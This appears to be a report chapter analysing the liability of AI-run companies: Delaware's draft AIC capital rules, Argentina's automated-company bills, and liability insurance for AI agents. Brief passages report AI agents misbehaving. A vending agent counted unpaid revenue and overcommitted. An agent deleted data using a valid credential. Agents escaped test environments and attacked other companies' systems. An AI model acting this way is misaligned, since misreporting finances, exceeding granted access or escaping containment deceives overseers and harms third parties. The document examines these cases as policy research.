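Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a company behaves when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. If it owns $1 million and might cause $10 million of harm, it can lose no more than $1 million, so it bears at most a tenth of the loss. Let x be the cost of its precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident with those precautions, h the harm and y the company's assets. The expected cost to society is

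x + p(x)h

but the expected cost to the company is only

x + p(x)y

Suppose the company can choose between four levels of care:

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to society | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| $8,000 | 2% | $208,000 | $28,000 |
| $50,000 | 1% | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| $120,000 | 0.5% | $170,000 | $125,000 |

Society does best if the company spends $50,000, but the company does best by spending $8,000. (Like Shavell's model, the table ignores the small effect of this spending on what the company has left to pay damages.)

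The company may also run a business that nobody should run because it costs society more than it earns. If the business brings in $100,000 before these costs, the company expects to keep $72,000, but even with the best precautions the cost to society is $150,000.

The table assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays nothing if it took reasonable care, so spending $50,000 would free it from liability. A company with $1 million would still prefer to spend $8,000 and risk the lawsuit, for a total expected cost of $28,000. For a company with $2.5 million, the expected cost of doing so would be $58,000, so it would spend the $50,000, although it could pay only a quarter of the harm. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also finds that the two rules give different incentives to a party that cannot pay in full.

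Such a company has little reason to buy insurance. If it had a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, full cover would cost at least $100,000, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the company would not bear if it were uninsured.

These incentives apply to any thinly funded company, whoever manages it. Shavell lists criminal penalties, especially prison, as one remedy for people with too little to lose. An AI agent has no reason to fear prison, so preventing recklessness in an AIC depends more on the company's capital and on how carefully its member supervises it than it would under a human manager.

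### The five-part capital test

Under § 81-102(1), an AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets five conditions. Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $250,000. The forklift company from the previous section has assets of $900,000, including $300,000 in cash, and owes $500,000. It would be adequately capitalized, but not if it also had a contingent liability of $200,000, which is a debt it might have to pay, such as damages from a customer's pending lawsuit.

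| Condition | Original position | With the $200,000 contingent liability |
|---|---|---|
| Can continue as a going concern | Assumed | Assumed |
| Has sufficient capital for its business | Assumed | Assumed |
| Can pay its debts as they fall due | Assumed | Assumed |
| Total assets exceed all liabilities plus the minimum | Pass: $900,000 against $750,000 | Fail: $900,000 against $950,000 |
| Cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum | Pass: $300,000 against $250,000 | Pass: $300,000 against $250,000 |

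The $250,000 figure is invented. The draft defines the minimum only as "the amount determined by the Secretary of State" and gives no formula, range or deadline for setting it. It is also unclear whether every AIC would have the same minimum. A substantial minimum would depart from American practice. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware required no minimum capital of ordinary corporations, and that some states with token minimums of $200 to $1,000 had repealed them.

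The result also depends on how the company values the lawsuit. If it has a 25% chance of losing the $200,000 claim and counts it as $50,000, it needs more than $800,000 in assets and passes, but it fails if it counts the full amount. The draft includes contingent liabilities but doesn't specify how to value them, and a member would prefer the lower figure.

Under the cash condition, money in a pledged or restricted account does not count, which stops an AIC from relying on money already promised to a lender. But the condition would also exclude $250,000 that the member put into an account reserved for injured people, even though that money would protect them better than cash the agent can spend.

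Someone also has to check whether an AIC passes the test. The draft does not require an AIC to publish its accounts, and the records it submits to the state would be confidential, so a warehouse could not check the company's cash before signing a contract. The agent manages the business and may prepare the figures. If it counted payments it had not received, as Andon Labs' vending agent did, an insolvent AIC could look solvent. The Sandbox Committee could require a monthly statement sent directly from the bank, which would at least show whether the AIC met the cash condition.

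### A claim larger than the company

If the AIC is in its original position when a forklift's brakes fail, and a warehouse worker has a valid claim for $5 million, the company now owes $5.5 million and has $900,000. If its creditors share the money in proportion to what they are owed, each receives about 16 cents per dollar. The worker receives about $818,000 and the other creditors share about $82,000. The worker loses more than $4.1 million even though the company passed the capital test on the morning of the accident.

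Equal sharing is an assumption, because § 81-606 requires the AIC to pay creditors "in order of priority". If the existing $500,000 is a bank loan secured on all the company's assets, the bank collects first and the worker receives at most $400,000. The lender could also be the member, since the draft lets a member who is a creditor collect alongside the others. A member can therefore reduce its risk by lending money to the AIC instead of contributing it, as long as it contributes enough to pass the test. A bankruptcy court can sometimes rank an owner's loan behind other debts, but the draft does this only for distributions (payments of company property to the owner) that the AIC owes the member.

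The AIC can also pay out its profits before the accident. Section 81-407 forbids a distribution that would leave the company below the capital test. In its original position, the company could distribute $50,000 in cash, because it must keep $250,000. If it then earned $2 million over the next 18 months, it could also pay all of that to the LLC, leaving no more money than before to compensate a worker injured in the nineteenth month. The agent can decide on these payments by itself (§ 81-406(b)).

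A member that knowingly accepts an unlawful distribution must repay it to the AIC (§ 81-408). But § 81-702 allows only the member to sue in the AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself unless a court-appointed receiver or bankruptcy trustee could take over the claim. The draft should let creditors enforce the repayment duty, as it does for the duty to contribute capital.

### What protects the member

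Section 81-303(a) applies the ordinary rule of limited liability, so the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. Under § 81-303(c), if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the act or omission took place, a claimant cannot hold the member liable solely by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or acted as its agent. The forklift company was adequately capitalized at that time, so its member keeps this protection even though the company later could not pay the worker.

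If the AIC had been undercapitalized that morning, the worker could make both arguments but would still have to persuade the court. The rule gives the member a reason to monitor the AIC's balance sheet every day, because a routine lawsuit could remove part of the member's liability protection without anyone noticing.

Capital does not protect the member in two situations. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which the draft defines to include conduct that the violator should have known was illegal. It is also liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can derive from its training, but it does not extend this presumption to the member. If a member pleads ignorance because it never read the agent's log, the claimant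 can answer that the member should have read it, since § 81-705 gives the member access to every record.

A member can also be liable for its own carelessness, because Section 81-302(c) preserves liability under other law for a person's own conduct. If the LLC maintained the forklifts and ignored a warning about the brakes, the worker could sue the LLC for negligence without relying on the AIC's debts. The claim would be harder to win if the only mistake was the agent's, because the worker would have to show that the LLC chose, instructed or supervised the agent carelessly.

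### Must the member pay in more after an accident?

To pass the test after the accident, the AIC would need more than $5.75 million in assets: the $5.5 million it owes plus the $250,000 minimum. It is at least $4.85 million short. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and § 81-403(c) lets a creditor enforce that duty. But § 81-303(a) protects the member from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". These provisions support opposite answers on whether the LLC owes the $4.85 million.

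A lawyer for the worker would read the duty literally. The LLC must pay in the money, the worker can sue to make it do so, and the AIC can then pay the $5 million in full. On this reading, limited liability covers only the AIC's own debts, and the contribution is a separate debt that the LLC owes to the AIC. It would then give the member very little protection, because every large claim against the AIC would create an equally large duty to contribute. The LLC's owners would keep their own limited liability. If the LLC had only $400,000 and paid in all of it, the worker would receive about $1.18 million.

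A lawyer for the LLC would argue that the liability shield limits the duty to maintain the AIC's capital. On this reading, the LLC must fund the AIC at the start and top it up during ordinary trading. If the AIC's cash fell from $300,000 to $200,000, for example, the LLC would owe $50,000. But forcing the LLC to contribute $4.85 million so that the AIC could pay a judgment would make it liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution", which § 81-303(a) rules out. The worker would receive about $818,000, and the LLC would lose only what it had already invested, roughly as under ordinary limited liability.

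Other parts of the draft fit the LLC's reading better. If the member had to cover every shortfall afterwards, there would be little purpose in making protection depend on adequate capital at the time of the act. For certain late claims against a dissolved AIC, § 81-604(d) also limits the member's liability to the assets it received after the dissolution. However, § 81-402 does not distinguish a shortfall caused by poor trading from one caused by an injury, so a court adopting this reading would have to invent the distinction. A judge looking for a compromise might cap the duty at the minimum capital, which would add $250,000 and raise the worker's payment to about $1.05 million.

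The choice of reading also affects how careful the LLC will be. Under its own reading, the LLC has $400,000 at stake (the AIC's assets minus its debts), which is 8% of the $5 million harm. Under the worker's reading, it could lose everything it owns. Shavell considers it useful to extend liability to another party when that party has assets and can control the injurer's behaviour. An LLC that can test the agent, restrict its tools and switch it off would have more of that control than a passive investor. But investors might refuse to fund an AIC if one accident could cost them far more than they had put in.

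Two further gaps would make the duty hard to enforce. First, the member can dissolve the AIC at any time, so it might do so the day after an accident and argue that the company no longer needs to stay adequately capitalized. The draft preserves the duty if the member dissolves, but does not address the AIC's own dissolution. Second, Section 81-704(a) requires the AIC to reimburse a member for costs it incurs in a lawsuit because of its position. The exceptions do not mention contributions, so a literal reading could let the LLC contribute $4.85 million under a court order and then claim the money back. A court would probably reject that result, but the legislature could avoid the problem, and settle the larger dispute, by adding one sentence stating where the contribution duty ends.

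### Optional insurance

Insurance could pay the worker without making the LLC responsible for the AIC's debts. The draft permits insurance but does not require it. Section 81-704(c) covers insurance against liability connected with being a member, and the AIC could presumably also buy an ordinary policy covering injuries under its general power to do whatever is convenient for its business.

Buying insurance does little to help the company meet the capital test. A $5 million policy would probably have paid the worker in full, but it would not reduce the minimum capital or count as cash. The committee could correct this by requiring insurance for approval, if insurers will sell it.

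### Congress's inquiry and the supporters' case

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the AIC. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer worries that the plan could shield owners and investors from liability for harm. He asked about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Congress has reason to take an interest in Delaware's company law because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn.

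Meyer's office told the news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, which is the only reply TechSpot mentions. TechSpot also cites Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

Supporters answer that a legal identity makes an agent's actions traceable and gives claimants someone to sue. They could make a stronger argument that an AIC with $250,000 in cash would be a better defendant than the companies owners can already create. The forklift LLC could set up an ordinary subsidiary today, give it $1,000 and let an agent run it. The LLC would have limited liability without a state-set capital minimum or a statutory duty to add capital. A claimant might persuade a court to disregard such a poorly funded subsidiary, but this isn't guaranteed.

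The comparison is less favourable for a business that would otherwise have run the agent itself. If the LLC rented out the forklifts in its own name, the worker could claim against everything it owned. The LLC could put most of its property out of the worker's reach by moving the business into an AIC. It could also keep the forklifts and lease them to the AIC, leaving the AIC with little more than its cash. The draft requires the LLC to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies (§ 8005(c)(9)), but does not require it to remain so.

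Comer's concern is therefore justified for some businesses, although the draft gives claimants more protection than they would have against an ordinary subsidiary. Baker's criticism is harder to answer, because the draft's sponsors have not explained why an owner who contributes an unspecified minimum of capital should keep the profits from a much larger risk.

### Fixed capital or capital scaled to risk

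A single minimum for every AIC would be simple to check but would suit few of them. The table compares the $250,000 minimum with a rule requiring capital equal to 20% of the largest plausible claim. The claims and the percentage are invented.

| AIC's business | Largest plausible claim | Share covered by $250,000 | Capital under the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking meeting rooms | $100,000 | All of it | $20,000 |
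| Renting forklifts | $5 million | 5% | $1 million |
| Arranging chemical deliveries | $50 million | 0.5% | $10 million |

The fixed rule requires more capital than the first business could plausibly owe, and almost nothing compared with what the third could owe. The draft already has one condition that varies with risk, which requires an AIC to have "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". But it gives no way to calculate the sufficient amount, so a member could learn it only from a judge's ruling after an accident.

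Even a scaled minimum need not cover the whole claim. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) shows that the best asset requirement in his model is lower than the possible harm, because a higher one shuts out people whose business is worth more than its expected harm. In one of his examples, scaled here to thousands of dollars, each business has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, an expected harm of $10,000. The third of owners who would gain $15,000 should therefore go ahead, while the rest, who would gain $5,000, should not.

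An asset requirement of $50,000 keeps out the owners who would gain $5,000, because those rich enough to qualify expect to pay at least that much in damages. It also keeps out anyone who would gain $15,000 but has less than $50,000 in assets. Compulsory insurance does better because a fair premium for full cover, $10,000, deters the owners who would gain $5,000 and admits those who would gain $15,000 and can afford the premium.

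Insurance works less well if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. The premium then stays the same even if the customer is careless, and a customer with full cover has little to lose from causing harm. Shavell finds that an asset requirement may then be better. An insurer could check whether an AIC has a spending cap or an approval gate, but it would have more trouble judging whether the agent's next model is safer than its last.

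Capital rules matter most for people who have no dealings with the company. In Shavell's analysis, customers who understand a risk can refuse to buy or demand a lower price, which gives the company some reason to reduce the risk even without such rules. A warehouse could ask the AIC for proof of insurance before renting a forklift, but the worker who drives it has no such opportunity. Shavell cites a 2002 US study in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs. He therefore suggests that these requirements may be better justified by the accidents they prevent than by the compensation they provide.

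To scale capital to risk, the Secretary of State would need to estimate the largest plausible claim. This would be difficult because new AICs have no loss history, their members benefit from a low estimate, and an agent can change the risk within hours. During a single sale, Andon Labs' vending agent promised far more than its shop could pay for, so a minimum set when the shop opened would have been out of date by the end of the sale.

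The committee could instead limit the agent's commitments to a multiple of the AIC's capital. With $250,000 in capital and a multiple of four, the payment and booking software would block any contract that took the open total above $1 million. The AIC could expand by adding capital, and nobody would have to forecast how much business the agent would do. This would protect suppliers and customers, but a limit on contracts does not limit the size of an injury claim. For the forklift company, the committee would also have to require injury insurance or more capital, and it could do either under its power to attach conditions to an approval.

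## Argentina's two bills on automated companies

Delaware's draft would give every AIC a single member with a duty to fund it. Two Argentine bills of 2026 would also recognise companies run by software, but they differ on whether such a company needs a responsible human. Current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people behind it, either directly or as representatives of another company, according to the business newspaper El Cronista.

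### The government's bill

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law of 1972. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let a company do business through algorithms or AI agents without any employees. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name, which would warn counterparties much as "AIC" would in Delaware.

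Marval lists no other duty specific to automated companies. The bill as submitted let AI systems make administrative decisions as well as do routine work, and did not require a responsible human, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). According to legal commentary cited in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), a director who configures or supervises an AI system would still be responsible for what it does. Neither Marval nor the press reports mention a special rule on who represents an automated company or on disclosing its owners, so the general company rules would presumably apply.

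The Next Web reports that the bill would make human shareholders optional, whereas Marval mentions only the absence of employees. Allowing companies to have no employees would be a much smaller change, since many ordinary companies have owners but no staff.

Some of the bill's general provisions would also loosen control over automated companies. A company that stated no purpose could carry on any lawful activity, whereas an AIC's purpose would limit what its agent could do. A single-owner company could own another single-owner company, which would let an investor put several companies between itself and the agent.

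### Separate rules for blockchain-based organisations

The same bill creates a company form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. The Next Web calls this the bill's most autonomous format, but it requires more people than an automated company does:

- Human administrators must run the DAO, and the public register must record when they take office and leave (Article 260).
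- A human representative must carry out any act that needs a person's signature.
- A human promoter, who sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. This liability to outsiders ends once the DAO is properly registered.
- A human compliance officer must serve wherever money-laundering rules apply.

The DAO's software must prevent people from buying or transferring tokens until they identify themselves (Article 261). Its digital books must be publicly verifiable and allow someone to reconstruct its finances at any later date (Article 263). The DAO must pay for harm its software causes from its own assets. Administrators are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or breaking the law or the DAO's rules.

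### The Senate's objections and the August change

The Senate's General Legislation Committee held its first hearing on 24 June. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation and the bill's main promoter, told senators there was no reason to think automated companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). No jurisdiction has tested AI-run companies at scale, so there is no track record to support or contradict him. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) describes doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

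Alejandro Ramírez, the Inspector General of Justice, whose office registers companies, replied that the reform would leave the existing rules on civil and criminal liability unchanged, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. But those rules were written for companies with people in charge, and keeping them does not settle who would be liable when a company has no one in charge.

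The government's senators revived the stalled debate on 11 August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). On 19 August their leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. iProfesional describes this as a change to DAOs, but the bill already required human administrators for those. The change matters more for automated companies, its main subject according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

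Bullrich described the new requirement in two ways. She first spoke of "physical" people being responsible, which would mean human beings. She then said the management body should include at least one "legal person", which in Argentine law means an organisation, with enough expertise to control automated systems. If an organisation is enough, an owner could appoint a second company with no assets, and the customer would still have no one who could pay.

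On 20 August, El Día reported that the bill was still in committee. The senators had not settled the wording of the change, and iProfesional did not expect the full Senate to vote before the second week of September.

### The SIMOSO bill, article by article

Marcela Marina Pagano, a member of the Cámara de Diputados (the lower house), sponsors the rival bill there, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. She agrees with the government that the 1972 law needs modernising, but objects to weakening responsibility in the process. Her slogan is "Argentina in 24 hours, but without ghost companies". SIMOSO would add to the 1972 law instead of replacing it.

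A low-risk company counts as registered if the registry does not decide within 24 working hours of a complete application (Article 12), unless the company has failed to identify its owners. For this purpose, SIMOSO defines an owner as any human who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes, directly or through other companies, or who controls the company in some other way (Article 5). A free public file would list these people (Article 13).

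Article 18 defines an automated company as one that runs its ordinary operations wholly or partly through algorithms or AI, without needing human employees for daily tasks. Such a company has legal personality and limited liability. Article 19 presumes that using AI in a company is lawful, but this does not excuse the company from paying for harm or complying with consumer and data protection law.

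Article 20 creates a voluntary register of "critical" algorithms and AI systems. If a company registers its systems and keeps the entries up to date, a court must presume that the company's responsible human was diligent unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption is similar to the legal protections Werbach proposes for registered agents. It gives the company a reason to update its entry whenever it replaces the model, a change that Delaware's public register would not record. But SIMOSO does not define "critical", and an up-to-date entry is weak evidence that anyone supervised the system.

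Article 21 requires every automated company to have at least one human compliance officer domiciled in Argentina. The officer must answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, employees and consumers, and is the contact for regulators and courts. The article could mean that the officer personally owes whatever the company owes its customers. But Article 20's presumption of diligence would be of little use if the officer had to pay regardless of fault, so a court could reasonably limit the officer's liability to failures of supervision.

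Article 22 would require liability insurance above a level of risk or business volume that the government would set later. Small ventures would be exempt. Pagano compares the cover to environmental and professional liability insurance, but that comparison does not establish whether insurers would sell it.

Article 23 requires the company to keep records that allow an authority or court to audit its relevant automated decisions. It doesn't specify a format or retention period, or require a copy to be kept outside the company, so the company could hold the only log and alter it. Regulators could find some failures through random audits, but Article 15 caps these at 5% a year of the companies registered under the simplified regime. If the registry audited the full 5% and chose purely at random, a company could expect an audit about once every 20 years, though the registry may give priority to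 riskier sectors.

SIMOSO covers DAOs separately, in Articles 24 to 27. A DAO active in Argentina must have a human contact there and loses its limited liability if it fails to identify its owners. If it operates anonymously, whoever ran the software or benefited from its activity has unlimited personal liability.

### When the human post stays empty

Article 21 also penalises leaving the compliance officer's post vacant. After 30 calendar days, the administrators and the partners who consented to or tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Their liability is joint and several, so a creditor can demand the full amount from any one of them.

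Suppose an automated company sells refurbished laptops online. Its compliance officer resigns on 1 June, the 30 days run out on 1 July, and the company appoints a replacement on 20 July.

| Date | New debt | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | $10,000 to a courier | The company |
| 10 June | $15,000 to an advertising agency | The company, and probably the administrators and partners too |
| 10 July | $25,000 to a wholesaler | The company, administrators and partners |
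| 25 July | $5,000 to a courier | The company |

Liability for the June debt is uncertain because the article suspends limited liability after 30 days but applies the suspension to obligations "arising during the vacancy". Read literally, that phrase also covers debts from the first 30 days once the deadline has passed, so the administrators and partners could owe $40,000. If the suspension covers only debts that arise after the deadline, they could owe $25,000. Appointing a replacement in July does not cancel their liability, because it restores the protection only for the future.

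It can also be hard to tell when an obligation arose. If a customer pays on 25 May for a laptop due on 15 June and it never arrives, the duty to deliver arose before the vacancy, but the duty to refund arose during it. SIMOSO does not specify which date counts.

The vacancy rule gives owners a strong reason to fill the post within a month. They could try to avoid the penalty by appointing someone for one day every four weeks, but Article 21 requires the post to be filled permanently, and a court could treat the gaps as one vacancy. It would be easier to permanently appoint someone who has no power over the agent, and the vacancy rule doesn't prevent that.

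### A seller that takes payment and cannot deliver

Suppose again that the laptop company has a compliance officer. Its agent sells 600 laptops at $500 each, taking in $300,000, and pays $240,000 in advance to a wholesaler, which then goes bankrupt. The company has $60,000 left and no other debts.

| | Government bill as submitted | With Bullrich's change | SIMOSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | The company | Also a responsible person or firm | Also a human compliance officer and all owners above 10% |
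| What can customers prove? | That they paid and received nothing | The same | Also what the agent decided, if the records are reliable |
| Who pays? | The company, and any director at fault | Perhaps also the responsible person or firm | The company, perhaps the compliance officer, and perhaps an insurer |

Under the government's original bill, customers could sue a registered company and share $60,000, or $100 each. To recover the other $400, they would need to show that a director was at fault, or use general company law to hold the owners liable. Bullrich's change would give them another defendant, but how much that helped would depend on whether the defendant was personally liable and had any money.

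SIMOSO would do more to help customers establish fault. Their receipts prove that they paid, but not that the agent received notice of the wholesaler's bankruptcy on Monday and kept selling until Friday. A court could order the company to produce the records that show this. If the company had registered its sales system, customers would have to overcome the presumption that the compliance officer was diligent, for example by showing that nobody had read a week of complaints. The presumption in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive favours the claimant instead.

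SIMOSO guarantees customers little extra money. If the compliance officer was liable but had only $30,000, each customer would receive another $50. A company of this size might fall below the insurance threshold, and an insurer might argue that a policy for damage to third parties does not cover refunds. SIMOSO also lets ordinary shops hold a token amount of capital and sets higher requirements only for activities such as finance, health and construction (Article 31).

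The owners would have to pay if they had used the AI abusively to harm customers, hidden their identity, or mixed the company's property with their own (Article 48). A bad advance payment to a wholesaler would probably not make them liable. If the company went bankrupt, Article 49 would extend the proceedings to the responsible human and the identified owners, but would not make them pay every debt. It would also require the keys to the company's digital wallets to be available, which would help if the agent had left money in cryptocurrency that nobody else could access.

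### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, according to The Next Web. Regulators would have a named structure to deal with, instead of software that could operate unnoticed and unaccountable under existing law. The argument is convincing on identification, because a customer could find the laptop company in a register but could not find the owner of an agent that used a throwaway email address. However, a dishonest owner could still use a throwaway address, and the category would not provide the missing $240,000.

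Other parts of the government's plan also weaken Milei's argument, because a legal category makes companies easier to regulate only if someone has the power to regulate them. Officials describe keeping AI itself free of regulation as one pillar of the reform, and Marval explains that the bill would bar registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict the new law or add conditions to it. If the company registry noticed that automated sellers often failed to deliver, it probably could not require them to hold customers' payments in a separate account.

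The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the company built on the site of Jayakarta. The liability objection applies well to the government's original rules on automated companies. The history supports it less well, because the Dutch company committed this violence under human directors and a human governor-general.

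Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He also wants developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons with rights. This is a strong objection to the bill if The Next Web is right that it would let an agent own a company. It is a weaker objection to a company that humans own and an agent manages, because the company is then the legal person and the agent remains its tool. Suleyman's argument also doesn't settle whether that company's owners deserve limited liability.

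### Whether the named human has any control

SIMOSO makes the compliance officer responsible for the system's lawful operation but gives the officer no express power to stop it, read its records or block a payment. It doesn't require the officer to have technical knowledge or limit how many companies one person may serve. An owner could pay someone a small monthly fee to be the responsible human for 50 automated sellers and keep all the passwords. That person could be blamed, like the employees Koch and Wellbrock call "liability buffers", but could not have prevented the laptop sales.

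Supporters of the rule could answer that the liability would lead people to demand control, which is plausible for people with savings and a professional reputation. A competent lawyer or accountant who might owe $240,000 could refuse the post without access to the logs, a working way to stop the agent, and insurance. Someone without savings or a reputation to lose may take the fee without asking for any control, so the judgment-proof problem applies to the responsible human as well as to the company.

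Bullrich's proposal is better on this point because it would put the responsible party on the management body and require enough expertise to control the system. SIMOSO does more to ensure that the responsible party is an identifiable human. A law could combine the two rules by requiring a human member of the management body who can suspend the agent and access its records. The company could prove once a year that this person can suspend the agent by having them stop it during a test sale.

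## Liability insurance for AI agents

SIMOSO's insurance article would help customers only if an insurer agreed to sell the policy, and in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. Under a liability policy, the insurer charges a premium and pays damages the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit. No jurisdiction appears to require companies to buy such a policy for general-purpose business agents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China and mentions no such requirement. Most companies that use agents therefore depend on policies they bought for other reasons.

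### A wrong order with no hacker

Suppose a firm that fits out commercial kitchens uses an agent to order parts. The agent misreads a drawing and orders 60 steel counters for a hotel, each 30 centimetres too long. The supplier made them to order and won't take them back, so the firm owes $90,000 for counters it can't use. The hotel's restaurant opens three weeks late, and the hotel claims $200,000 for lost business. Nobody has broken into a computer, and the mistake has caused no injury or physical damage.

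| Policy | What it normally covers | Why the insurer may not pay |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to property, and wrongs such as libel | The hotel lost only money |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from mistakes in the firm's professional work | Ordering parts may not count as professional work |
| Cyber | Losses from intrusions and data breaches, and sometimes from system failures | There was no intrusion, and the ordering system worked |
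| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers ran the company badly | The hotel's claim is against the firm |

The firm's professional liability policy is the most likely to pay. If that insurer accepts the hotel's claim and the firm bears the first $25,000, the insurer pays $175,000. The firm still has to pay $115,000, including the supplier's bill, which is an ordinary business debt that liability insurance doesn't normally cover. A related policy for technology companies could cover software errors, as the law firm Fenwick notes, but the agent's developer is more likely than a kitchen firm to have one.

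The PocketOS deletion looks more like a cyber claim, because it destroyed data. But the agent used a valid credential, and many cyber policies assume an attacker. Insurers are debating whether an agent fits their definition of an attacker, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), a Reuters story. CSIS reports similar doubts about the word "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what an agent does.

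Most of these policies don't mention AI at all. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it made up more than 90% of their exposure to agents in March 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) lists cyber, directors', general liability and technology policies as the main types with silent cover. Unclear wording can favour the customer, because courts usually interpret it against the insurer that wrote it, but the customer may have to go to court to establish that a loss is covered.

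### New exclusions and redrafted cyber policies

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big I. ISO defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, which would include an agent built on a language model. The exclusion wouldn't affect the kitchen firm, whose general liability policy wouldn't cover the hotel's loss anyway. It could matter a lot to Delaware's imaginary forklift company, because general liability insurance is meant to cover claims like the injured worker's.

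Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's exclusion bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS. If the hotel's lawyer alleged that an AI agent placed the order, the insurer could refuse to pay even if an employee had placed it.

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report that regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, but Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate under 1%. The two approval rates may be based on different filings, or one may include requests still awaiting a decision. Both sources suggest that regulators rarely object.

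Insurers may not use an AI exclusion even after regulators approve it. AIG obtained permission but told regulators it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, but the extent will become clear only as customers renew. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". In July, Verisk confirmed that it was considering further exclusions specifically for agents.

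CSIS also reproduces a table, based on work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy. The table lists 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. The number of exclusions overstates the gap in cover, because some combinations pair a risk with a policy that was never meant to cover it, such as bodily injury with patent insurance, and a company needs only one policy that covers its loss. For the kitchen firm, only the wording of its professional policy is likely to matter.

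Cyber insurers are also changing their policy wording. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing theirs, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. So far this has produced a divided market with no clear standard, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

### Specialist cover

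A few insurers and agencies now sell policies written for AI. CSIS describes the main ones:

| Provider | What triggers payment or falls within the cover | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than a target agreed in advance | The customer and insurer must agree on a way to measure performance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output or regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
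| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification required |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement, or breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

The kitchen firm couldn't use AXA XL's cover, because its agent runs on another company's model. A performance policy might not help either. If the agreed target allowed mistakes in 2% of orders and the agent made 15 mistakes in 1,000, it would have met the target. The insurer would pay nothing, even though one mistake cost $290,000. An ordinary policy with added wording that covers AI could suit a small firm better. In June 2026, the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines.

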